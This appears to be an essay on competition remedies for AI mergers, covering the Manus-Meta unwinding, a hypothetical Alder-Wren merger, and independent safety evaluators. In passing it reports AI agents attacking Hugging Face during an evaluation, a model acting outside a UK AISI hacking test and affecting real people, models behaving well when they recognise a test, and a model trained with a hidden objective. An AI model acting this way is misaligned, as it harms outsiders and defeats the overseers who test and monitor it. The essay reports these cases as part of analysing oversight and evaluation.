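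The partnerships have changed since the FTC study. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI and have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. A court could order Microsoft to sell its shares, much as du Pont had to sell its stake in General Motors, but the other terms would remain. If the court cancelled the cloud contract as well, OpenAI would have to find a huge amount of computing power somewhere else.

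Chip suppliers can also gain influence through software. Developers who write for CUDA, Nvidia's own system for its chips, may find it hard to switch to another maker's chips. Bologa reports that the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face could tie the platform's users to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with other companies' chips. Nvidia also builds its own AI models, and Kwon writes that the engineers from Poolside will work on them.

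Heron would therefore have to buy computing power from companies that might also be its competitors. It would need that power quickly, before its copied model lost its customers. If a cloud company offered a discount in return for shares in Wren, exclusive terms and access to its methods, Heron might have little choice but to accept.

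## What did the separation of Manus from Meta achieve?

No authority seems to have separated a frontier developer from its buyer yet, but China has made Meta give up Manus, a smaller AI company. Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as researching a market or building a website. By September 2026 it was independent again and run by its founders.

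The reversal took eight months, compared with more than three years for Meta's separation from Giphy. An authority can evidently restore an AI company's independence quickly in some conditions. But Manus had no frontier model to divide and apparently no safety research to restore, and China was trying to keep control of technology and talent rather than protect competition or safety.

### From the purchase to the order

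Manus started in China under a parent company, Butterfly Effect. In spring 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued it at roughly $500 million. That July, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of people and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*. The move bypassed American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

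Meta announced at the end of December that it was buying Manus and that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership". Fortune (2025) reported that Manus would stop operating in China and stay in Singapore, where most of its employees were. Davis Polk, Meta's law firm, wrote in *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI* that Meta would keep selling the Manus service and also integrate it into its own products.

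In January China's commerce ministry opened a review of whether the deal had complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). In March regulators summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, and later barred them from leaving the country. When reporters asked about the ban that month, China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of one.

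The order came on 27 April from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, which also reviews foreign investment for security risks. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, quotes the one-line order in full. It prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to "withdraw the acquisition transaction". Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" and said it expected an appropriate resolution.

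### Taking the companies apart

By then Manus's staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore, where work continued without the two executives. Meta had also shared tools and data with Manus, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). A memo told the employees to move existing projects onto Meta's own systems because the company was "sunsetting" Manus. This was five months after the purchase, so each side had already had plenty of time to learn how the other worked.

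The payments looked harder to reverse. Meta had paid Manus's shareholders, and Benchmark had already passed its share on to its own investors, according to The Information's *The Asterisk on Benchmark's Manus Exit* (2026). Frank Aquila, a mergers lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, told the publication that Meta would have difficulty getting its money back from them. He called it "almost impossible" to undo what had been done.

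Nobody had to recover the money from Benchmark, because Meta sold Manus to a partly new group of owners. Early reports differed on the terms. On 11 June Stan wrote that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. A week later, Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relayed a report that early Chinese backers would pay the full $2 billion. The figures are compatible if the founders were raising only part of the price.

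The best account of the final terms is Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026), which relies on one unnamed person close to Manus. The buyers, who paid $2 billion, included three earlier investors: the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG. Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. Tencent was not expected to have control, and Manus's managers planned to join the buyback, according to now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, citing the *Financial Times*.

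Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon be independent. It also told users that it would delete data that some of them had generated since 29 December, the day Meta took over. Affected users could back up their files on 23 August and restore them on 25 August, but would lose access to their accounts for about two days. Most users who paid attention to the message should therefore have kept their work, but anyone who missed it may have lost eight months of work.

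Manus formally resumed independent operation on 1 September under Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The number of other staff who returned does not seem to be public.

Meta recovered most or all of what it had paid for Manus, unlike when it sold Giphy. Nobody seems to have reported whether Meta kept any of Manus's code or received a licence to it. Either way, Meta's engineers kept whatever they had learned.

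### How Manus has done since

At the end of September, Manus launched a new version of its agent and an app called Cue, which gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet (Constantin, 2026, *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email, phone*). In early October, it raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). If the $4 billion includes the new money, investors valued the existing business at about $3.5 billion, 75 per cent more than the buyers had paid Meta two months earlier.

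That is a much better start than Grail's. But a valuation reflects investors' hopes, and Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) connects the new funding with the enthusiasm for AI in China's capital markets. Kwoka and Valletti measure success by survival after two to four years, so it is far too early to call Manus a success. Its return largely to its original owners is also a bad sign, given their findings.

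### Why it took months

Manus was easy to separate because Meta had owned it for only four months when the order came. It still had its own product and paying customers. In February it launched agents inside messaging apps, starting with Telegram, a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

Meta seems not to have contested China's order in court, and that probably saved more time than anything else. Short integration cannot fully explain how quickly Manus was separated. Meta and Illumina had barely integrated Giphy and Grail, but those separations took far longer because both owners fought the authorities.

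Meta has not explained why it complied, but there are plausible reasons. Two of the people it had paid for could not leave China. Chinese companies also buy a lot of advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so a long dispute with Beijing could have cost Meta far more than Manus was worth. And since the buyers offered $2 billion, Meta had little to gain by holding out for more.

China's hold over the founders mattered because it was unclear, when the order came out, how China could annul a deal involving a company based in Singapore. Xiao and Ji were in China and could not leave. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) cites an August *Financial Times* report that China planned to lift the travel ban, although the separation plan still needed final approval from regulators. The regulators also told Manus that its operations would not be affected once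 the separation was complete. The founders therefore had strong personal and commercial reasons to finish quickly. By 8 October Xiao was free to travel. Singapore's government said in July that the deal had not broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

The commission also had very little to prove in public. Its one-line order defined no market and gave no evidence of harm, whereas the FTC spent almost five years trying to prove its case against Meta and lost. A regulator that doesn't have to explain its decisions will act faster, but outsiders can't check whether those decisions are justified, and other companies have to guess what the rule is. Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, suggested in his interpretation of the order that regulators might consider where a technology came from, where its core research took place, the founders' nationality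 and how the company had moved abroad.

American and European authorities could copy some of this by acting within the first few months, cutting off each company's access to the other's systems and inviting former investors to bid. They could not keep a company's founders in the country to speed up a sale, and few people would want them to.

### Would it work for a frontier developer?

Manus's product is a framework that runs on large language models from other companies, and Manus does not train a frontier model itself. Its first agents used Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. Meta and Manus therefore do not appear to have had a jointly trained model to copy or a training cluster to divide, and Manus did not have to produce a successor to a frontier model. Manus needs its own software, engineers who understand it, and suppliers willing to sell access to models. If one supplier refuses,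 Manus can try another, whereas a buyer of Wren would have to replace the model itself.

The sums of money are also very different. A frontier developer spending the $5 billion a year assumed earlier would use up the $500 million that Manus raised in a little over five weeks. Manus's former investors could afford to buy it back and knew what they were getting. Heron, the buyer Wren invented, might have wanted payment from Alder to take the business. Aquila's objection about the money would then be much stronger, because a resale at the original price requires a buyer willing to pay it.

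The case is better evidence about whether founders will return. Xiao, Ji and Zhang all came back to lead the company and released a new product within a month. A court that wanted to restore Wren might do well to find out early whether its founders would come back, and on what terms. But Meta had employed Manus's founders for only eight months, and two of them were stuck in China for much of that time. Wren's founders might have left Alder years before a court ruled.

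Manus was never a frontier developer, so neither its purchase nor the reversal changed the number of frontier developers. The separation did restore an independent maker of agents that could compete with Meta. A competition authority would have asked whether Tencent, a large technology company with its own AI products, was suitable as Manus's largest shareholder. The Chinese order did not address that question.

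There is no public sign that Manus had a team studying the safety of AI models. It presumably tests its own agents, and an agent with a wallet and a phone number needs careful testing. But those are product tests, and Manus could examine the underlying models only as a customer. The reversal let Manus's founders decide again when an agent is ready to release, and they may be more or less cautious than Meta would have been.

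### What China wanted

The commission's one-line statement gave no reason beyond the law, but the commerce ministry's review had covered technology exports and investment abroad. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China regards AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset". By that measure, the order partly succeeded. Chinese investors replaced an American owner, and *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) counts the company as a Chinese competitor again. But the company kept its base in Singapore, and Meta had already had five months to study its technology.

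China has since tightened its control over who can leave the country. In September it introduced rules that bar citizens from leaving if officials consider them a potential threat to national technology security (The Business Times, *China tightens travel curbs for citizens deemed potential tech security threats*, 2026). Two weeks later, The Business Times reported that travel restrictions now also covered the spouses and children of people whose work the state considers vital to its security (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

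The harm these travel restrictions do to safety could easily outweigh any safety benefit from restoring Manus. The separation gave AI engineers one more independent employer. But a researcher who cannot leave the country cannot take a job with a foreign developer or an outside evaluator if she objects to how her company tests its models. She may hesitate to object at all if officials can also stop her family from travelling.

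## Which parts of independent safety capacity could a remedy restore?

Manus apparently had no safety researchers to win back, but Wren had a respected team of testers before Alder bought it. An order to sell Wren could let Heron, the inexperienced buyer imagined earlier, recruit those testers and copy the model they worked on. The order would not let the testers examine Alder's next model, guarantee their salaries or give anyone the power to delay a release. An authority would have to arrange those things separately, and could arrange most of them without breaking up Alder.

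### Who does the checking

Three kinds of organisation can check a frontier model from outside the company that built it. A rival developer's safety team knows how such models are made, but it normally has only a customer's access to a competitor's model. An outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, can study several developers' models if each developer grants it access. A public institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is publicly funded and answers to ministers instead of shareholders.

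A break-up restores only the rival's safety team, and only if the new owner funds it. Evaluators and institutes survive a merger, though it may weaken them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside these companies might start running without permission. When several developers take part, one that refuses stands out, and an evaluator it turns away can still work with the others. If two of the four merged, each remaining company could probably insist on stricter terms. Selling Wren would therefore help evaluators a little by giving them one more company to work with.

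### The five parts

| Part | What the merger removes | What a divestiture returns | What an authority would have to order besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A testing team that does not answer to Alder | The testers who accept Heron's offer | Release from confidentiality terms, and pay that makes moving worthwhile |
| Computing power | Chips that Wren could use for its own tests | Nothing, if Wren's cloud contract has lapsed | A reserved share of Alder's chips, or money to rent others |
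| Model access | The right to examine Wren's model without asking Alder | A copy of the joint model, but none of Alder's later ones | Access to Alder's models during training, for evaluators Alder did not choose |
| Money | Wren's safety budget | Whatever Heron decides to spend | A fund that neither company can cut off |
| Authority | Wren's freedom to delay its own releases and criticise Alder's | The same freedom, in Heron's hands | A right to publish, and a public body able to act on the findings |

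On the earlier assumptions, Heron would recruit between 48 and 153 of Wren's 400 people, and it might get very few of the testers. Replacing the testers would be hard because few people do this work, and developers, evaluators and governments all recruit from that small group. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to carrying out California's 2025 law on frontier AI, concludes that the state needs a stronger evaluation system. By the time the guide came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the state's emergency office, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI.

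A court could restore money by ordering a payment, but Heron might not spend it on testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 testers cost $40 million a year and the chips for their experiments another $60 million. Heron was already $5.9 billion short over 18 months. Closing the team would save $150 million over that period, or about 2.5 per cent of the gap. That would not rescue Heron, but the team brings in no revenue and would be an obvious early cut. Basic research at Bell Labs eventually suffered in much the same way after it lost its guaranteed income. A fund that paid only for safety testing would protect the work better, and it could pay a university or an outside evaluator instead of Heron.

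Wren's testers would also lose their access to Alder's models on the day of the sale. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that such access matters a lot. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result fits what evaluators report from real cases.

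Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company before its release, and may behave well in a final test because it recognises the test. Much also depends on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer. But the argument still holds for Heron's testers, who would see only Alder's finished products.

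A sale does least to restore authority. Wren's testers could advise their own managers to delay a release, and those managers could ignore them. The testers never had any power over Alder except to criticise it in public. A competition regulator can't return a power that the merger didn't take away, so a legislature would have to create it by law or Alder would have to accept it in a settlement.

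### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models and has asked METR to review several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

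The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk. But METR thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's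 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An evaluator with only the public version could not have reached that last judgement. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, but if it had used its veto, the public might never have known the review existed.

The terms of access were already changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time the risk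 from models that speed up AI research, but it thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR could now publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. But in the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Deeper access gave METR more evidence to judge, but its readers could check less of its reasoning. Because competition is the reason for this secrecy, selling Wren to a strong rival would give Alder another reason to redact.

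The blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges's verdict seems too harsh, given what METR later published that autumn, but he is right that Anthropic can revoke the arrangement. A merger would make this weakness worse, because a promise Wren had made to METR would not necessarily bind Alder.

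Voluntary terms also vary between companies. In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI, but the pilot that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and sets rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of what Altman pledged. No regulator could hold OpenAI to that pledge.

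### What a public institute can do

The AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, comes closest to having all of the first four parts. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers. But Parliament gave it no power to demand a model or stop a release, and it still seems to depend on agreements with developers. Such agreements can be slow to take effect. Leading companies promised at a summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the institute do so.

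Its access has improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of the 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

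The institute published these results on 4 August even though they embarrassed both the developer and the institute, which is good evidence of its independence. The incident also shows that money and access are not enough if the testers cannot contain a model. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. If Alder bought Wren, the institute would keep its staff, computers and budget, but it would have to negotiate with one company instead of two.

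### When a developer buys the testers

Developers have also bought companies that make testing tools or hired their staff, and those companies have usually stopped serving other customers. In April 2025, OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, which helped businesses evaluate AI products, and the start-up said it would wind down its own products. That summer, Anthropic hired the founders and several engineers of Humanloop, which sold similar tools, and Humanloop closed its service in September. In December, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software let researchers monitor training runs. Neptune gave its other customers a few months to leave.

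Promptfoo is a partial exception. It makes a popular open-source tool that attacks an AI application to find its weaknesses. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company and said the open-source project would continue. Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that OpenAI later scheduled its own hosted testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November. OpenAI apparently expected users to move to Promptfoo. Businesses that use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's now depend on software that OpenAI controls. But if OpenAI neglected or biased the tool, anyone could copy the code and maintain a separate version, which nobody could do with Neptune's hosted service.

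These companies mostly tested ordinary products, so losing them matters less for catastrophic risk than losing METR or Apollo would. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI is in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

An evaluator can also lose its independence if another company buys it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate, and it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about making Hugging Face one of its evaluators. Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If these plans go ahead, Hugging Face would be assessing a company in which its parent had a large stake.

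### Orders that leave the company whole

An authority could leave Wren with Alder and order Alder to admit evaluators, set aside chips, pay for monitors or separate its safety staff from the rest of the company. In a merger case, a court would have to tie each measure to the competition the merger removed, and some might fail that test. A settlement gives authorities more room. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted several conditions. One condition kept a safety committee that can halt releases under the non-profit that controls the company. The committee's chair may not be a director of the business.

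That committee is a real example of internal separation. Its power covers releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. Alder could likewise give Wren's testers their own board and budget. This would be cheap and quick, but the testers would still work for Alder. They would count as independent safety capacity only if Alder lost the power to sack them or cut their funds.

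An access order could do more, but only if it covered models still in training, let the authority choose the evaluators, and allowed Alder to redact only on listed grounds, such as instructions for making a weapon. Someone outside the company, such as a public institute with the right security clearance, should rule on disputed redactions. The order would also need to bind any later owner of Alder.

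California may soon try something similar by law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One covers bodies that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers were still struggling with evaluators' conflicts of interest. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the verification bodies will review models and make recommendations, a much weaker power than being able to stop a release.

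The state's advisers proposed much stronger rules on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes their plan, which would require developers to accept independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit how far AI systems design their own successors. The plan would supply the authority that evaluators lack, and it would apply to Alder whether or not Alder had bought other companies.

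Two of the bills that followed on 7 December directly concern the five parts. The Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would set minimum spending on safety and security, among many other things. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both but calls the second far more aggressive and expects some very good objections to it. Neither is law, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

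The second bill would also require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers, and an independent party would have to verify the figures (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). An order to reserve chips needs this kind of check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a team studying how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had already dissolved the team by then.

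Reserving chips need not cost much. If Alder spent $3 billion of its $5 billion a year on computing, 2 per cent of that computing would be worth $60 million, the amount assumed above for Wren's team. The testers would need the right to choose when to use the chips, because Alder could otherwise offer them only weeks when demand is low and keep the chips for itself just before a release.

An order that combined access, chips and money would probably restore more of the five parts than a sale to Heron would. But it would not bring back a second employer for researchers who disagree with Alder, or a second company deciding for itself when a model is ready, so it would be a poor substitute if those were the main losses.

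### What audit reform achieved

Governments have tried to restore independent checking before, in accounting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning more from other work for Enron than from the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a public board, funded by a levy on listed companies, to inspect auditors' work. Accounting firms could still sell consulting to other clients, and several that had sold their consulting arms around that time later built new ones.

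The ban on consulting may have achieved less than Congress hoped. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their accounts in the years before the Act. They found no consistent link between these corrections and two of the services that Congress later banned, designing financial computer systems and carrying out internal audits. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, while those that bought miscellaneous other services had more.

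The evidence for inspection is better. Some countries, including China, refused to let the American board inspect their auditors. Among foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared those the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, differences that were absent before inspections began. Inspection has not made audits reliable, however. The board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, although it deliberately picks many risky ones.

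Britain chose internal separation after the construction company Carillion failed in 2018. Its audit regulator asked the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately by June 2024, with their own accounts and an independent board, and to pay audit partners out of audit profits. The share of audits it inspected at the seven largest firms that were good or needed only limited improvement rose from 67 per cent in 2019/20 to 77 per cent in 2022/23. Three of the seven did not have to separate, and the regulator was becoming stricter in those years, so the separation may explain little of the rise.

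EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, tried to go further and split itself into two companies. It gave up in April 2023, after its partners could not agree on how many tax specialists should stay with the auditors, who need them to check clients' accounts. Alder would face the same dispute over engineers who both build its models and know how to test them.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows how far AI is from these rules. One of them is Accenture, which began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. American rules would bar an accounting firm from auditing a company with which it had such a partnership.

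Financial auditors can also check a company's figures against accounting standards, which define what those figures should contain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI developers make no such standardised claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Until that changes, an AI auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without learning whether the model is safe. Publishing the evidence matters more for AI than for accounting, because other researchers have to judge the method as well as the result.

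### How to tell whether the capacity is back

Before issuing an order, an authority should decide what would count as success and choose signs that outsiders can observe. The clearest sign is whether a team can reproduce one of Alder's published safety test results on the same model, using its own staff and chips and without Alder's help. If the team had to ask Alder's engineers how to run the test, the order would have restored access but not know-how. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise says repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

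To test whether the team could find something new, the authority could copy Anthropic's experiment and ask a third party to train a model with a hidden fault. Repeating a test does not prove that ability. A team that missed the fault would need better people or deeper access, and the authority could find out which by comparing teams with different levels of access.

The team's funding is easy to check. The team should already have enough money to cover salaries and computing through at least two generations of Alder's models, and it should come from a source that neither Alder nor Heron can cut off.

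An evaluation team's independence can be tested only when it disagrees with Alder. If the team publishes a finding Alder wanted to suppress and still has its office space and system access six months later, that is stronger evidence of independence than any contract could provide. The authority to delay a release also needs to be tested in a real case. When the team reports a serious danger, someone outside Alder should be able to delay the release within days, and should have to explain publicly any decision not to.

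The authority should repeat these checks for several years, because restored independence may not last, as it did not at St. Luke's hospital.

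## Would review before closing do better?

If an authority had blocked Alder's purchase of Wren, Wren would still have its testers, its cloud contract and its own model, and nobody would need to check whether they had been restored. But the authority would have had to rely on a prediction of the deal's effects, and would have needed the legal power to review the deal.

Review before closing would very probably do better for a merger between two established frontier developers. Its record is much worse with young companies whose importance becomes clear only years later, and buyers have found ways to take over an AI start-up's staff and technology without review.

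### How sure should an authority be before it blocks a deal?

Kwoka and Valletti built a simple economic model of when an authority should act. The authority can intervene before a merger, which is cheaper and easier but relies on a prediction that may be wrong. Or it can wait and see what the merger does. It then knows more, but Kwoka and Valletti assume that enforcement costs more. Waiting is better only if a later remedy would be both effective and affordable. If breakups are too difficult and conduct rules do not work, the authority learns that a merger was harmful too late to do much about it, so it should block more deals at the start.

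The economists admit that this result is unsurprising, but it matters because later remedies often fail, as in the 44 per cent of their cases where the divested assets left the market. The economists want stronger presumptions against mergers in concentrated markets, closer scrutiny of companies that keep buying digital start-ups, and more money for the agencies.

A separate calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the prospects of a later remedy should count. Let B be the benefit of a harmless merger and H the harm a bad one does if nobody corrects it. The authority eventually detects every bad merger and spends C on a remedy, which works with probability q. By then a share d of the harm has already happened. Allowing a bad merger therefore costs H(1 − q(1 − d)) + C on average. If blocking a deal simply leaves things as they were, the authority should block when the probability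 of harm exceeds

B / (B + H(1 − q(1 − d)) + C)

Let B = 1, H = 4, d = 0.5 and C = 0.5. If the remedy works nine times in ten, the average loss from a bad merger is 2.7 and the threshold is 1/3.7, or about 27 per cent. If it works three times in ten, the loss rises to 3.9 and the threshold falls to about 20 per cent. An authority that saw a 25 per cent chance of harm in Alder's purchase should therefore allow it if Wren would be easy to separate later, and block it if separation would be hard.

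An authority with no later powers would also have a threshold of 20 per cent, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2. When q is 0.3, a remedy prevents harm worth 0.6 on average and costs 0.5, so it is barely worth attempting. An agency with such a weak remedy should not approve a doubtful deal on the grounds that it can intervene later.

| What is assumed | Block if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| The remedy works 90% of the time | 27% |
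| It works 56% of the time, the highest rate consistent with Kwoka and Valletti's survival figure | 23% |
| It works 30% of the time | 20% |
| It works 90% of the time, but the authority detects only half of bad mergers | 23% |
| It works 90% of the time, but a bad merger does twice the harm | 17% |

Full detection is a generous assumption, because the American agencies hardly ever reopen a merger they have reviewed, as *A Proposal to Invigorate Ex Post Merger Policy* also notes. The threshold depends more on the size of the harm than on the remedy's success rate. Doubling the harm lowers the threshold by ten points, while cutting the success rate from 90 to 30 per cent lowers it by seven.

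All these thresholds are far below the standard in European law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the Commission must show that harm is more likely than not, and the CMA applies a similar standard after an in-depth investigation. In this calculation, a threshold of 50 per cent would be right only if the harm from a bad merger were no greater than the benefit from a harmless one. The American test of a "reasonable probability" is looser, though judges do not express it as a number. Kwoka and Valletti's stronger presumptions would narrow the gap.

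### If the harm is irreversible

If all the harm happens before a remedy can take effect (d = 1), the remedy's success rate makes no difference. A sensible authority would not spend money on a remedy, and the threshold would be 20 per cent.

Irreversible harm may also be much larger. If Wren's independent testers would have caught a fault that later caused a disaster, H might be 40 instead of 4, and the threshold would fall to 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent. At that level an authority would block almost any merger between developers. But a merger might also prevent a disaster. In the race model described earlier, a leader with a longer lead can be more careful, so blocking Alder's purchase could be the irreversible mistake. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the formula's result for catastrophic risk will mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever chose the numbers.

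A more modest reason for caution is that companies can often propose a blocked deal again, or get some of its benefits through a contract, whereas nobody can be sure of restoring a merged developer. If half of B survives a prohibition, blocking a harmless merger loses only 0.5, and the threshold at q = 0.3 falls from 20 to about 11 per cent. This argument fails if Wren is running out of money and cannot wait.

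### What early review missed

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp is the best-known deal that early review let through. The European Commission approved it in 2014, as the FTC had. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services, but two years later it began to do so. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information but left the approval in place. The authorities lost their chance to keep the two companies apart easily, but no court has found that they should have blocked the deal.

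Google's purchase of DoubleClick is a clearer case of bad prediction. According to Blankertz and colleagues, many companies in the industry warned the authorities about what would follow. FTC economists replied that five things would all have to be true before Google could profitably extend its power from one market to another. The European Commission reasoned similarly and approved the deal without conditions in 2008, because it thought Google would lose more than it gained by bundling search advertising with DoubleClick's software. Google later tied DoubleClick's software to its advertising exchange, and Judge Brinkema ruled in 2025 that this was illegal. The Commission had considered a slightly different bundle, but it had worried far too little about what Google could do.

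Blankertz and colleagues blame the economic theory that both authorities relied on, which treats mergers between direct competitors as the main danger and sets very demanding tests for all others. They think the warnings came true in both of the deals they describe in detail, so these examples cannot show how often such warnings are right.

By one count, the Commission has reviewed only four of Google's more than 250 purchases since 2004. It approved the purchases of DoubleClick, the phone maker Motorola Mobility and the homework app Photomath without conditions, and that of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit with conditions. Many of the other companies were tiny and posed no threat to anyone, so the small share reviewed doesn't measure how often the Commission failed. But it also did not review the purchase of DeepMind.

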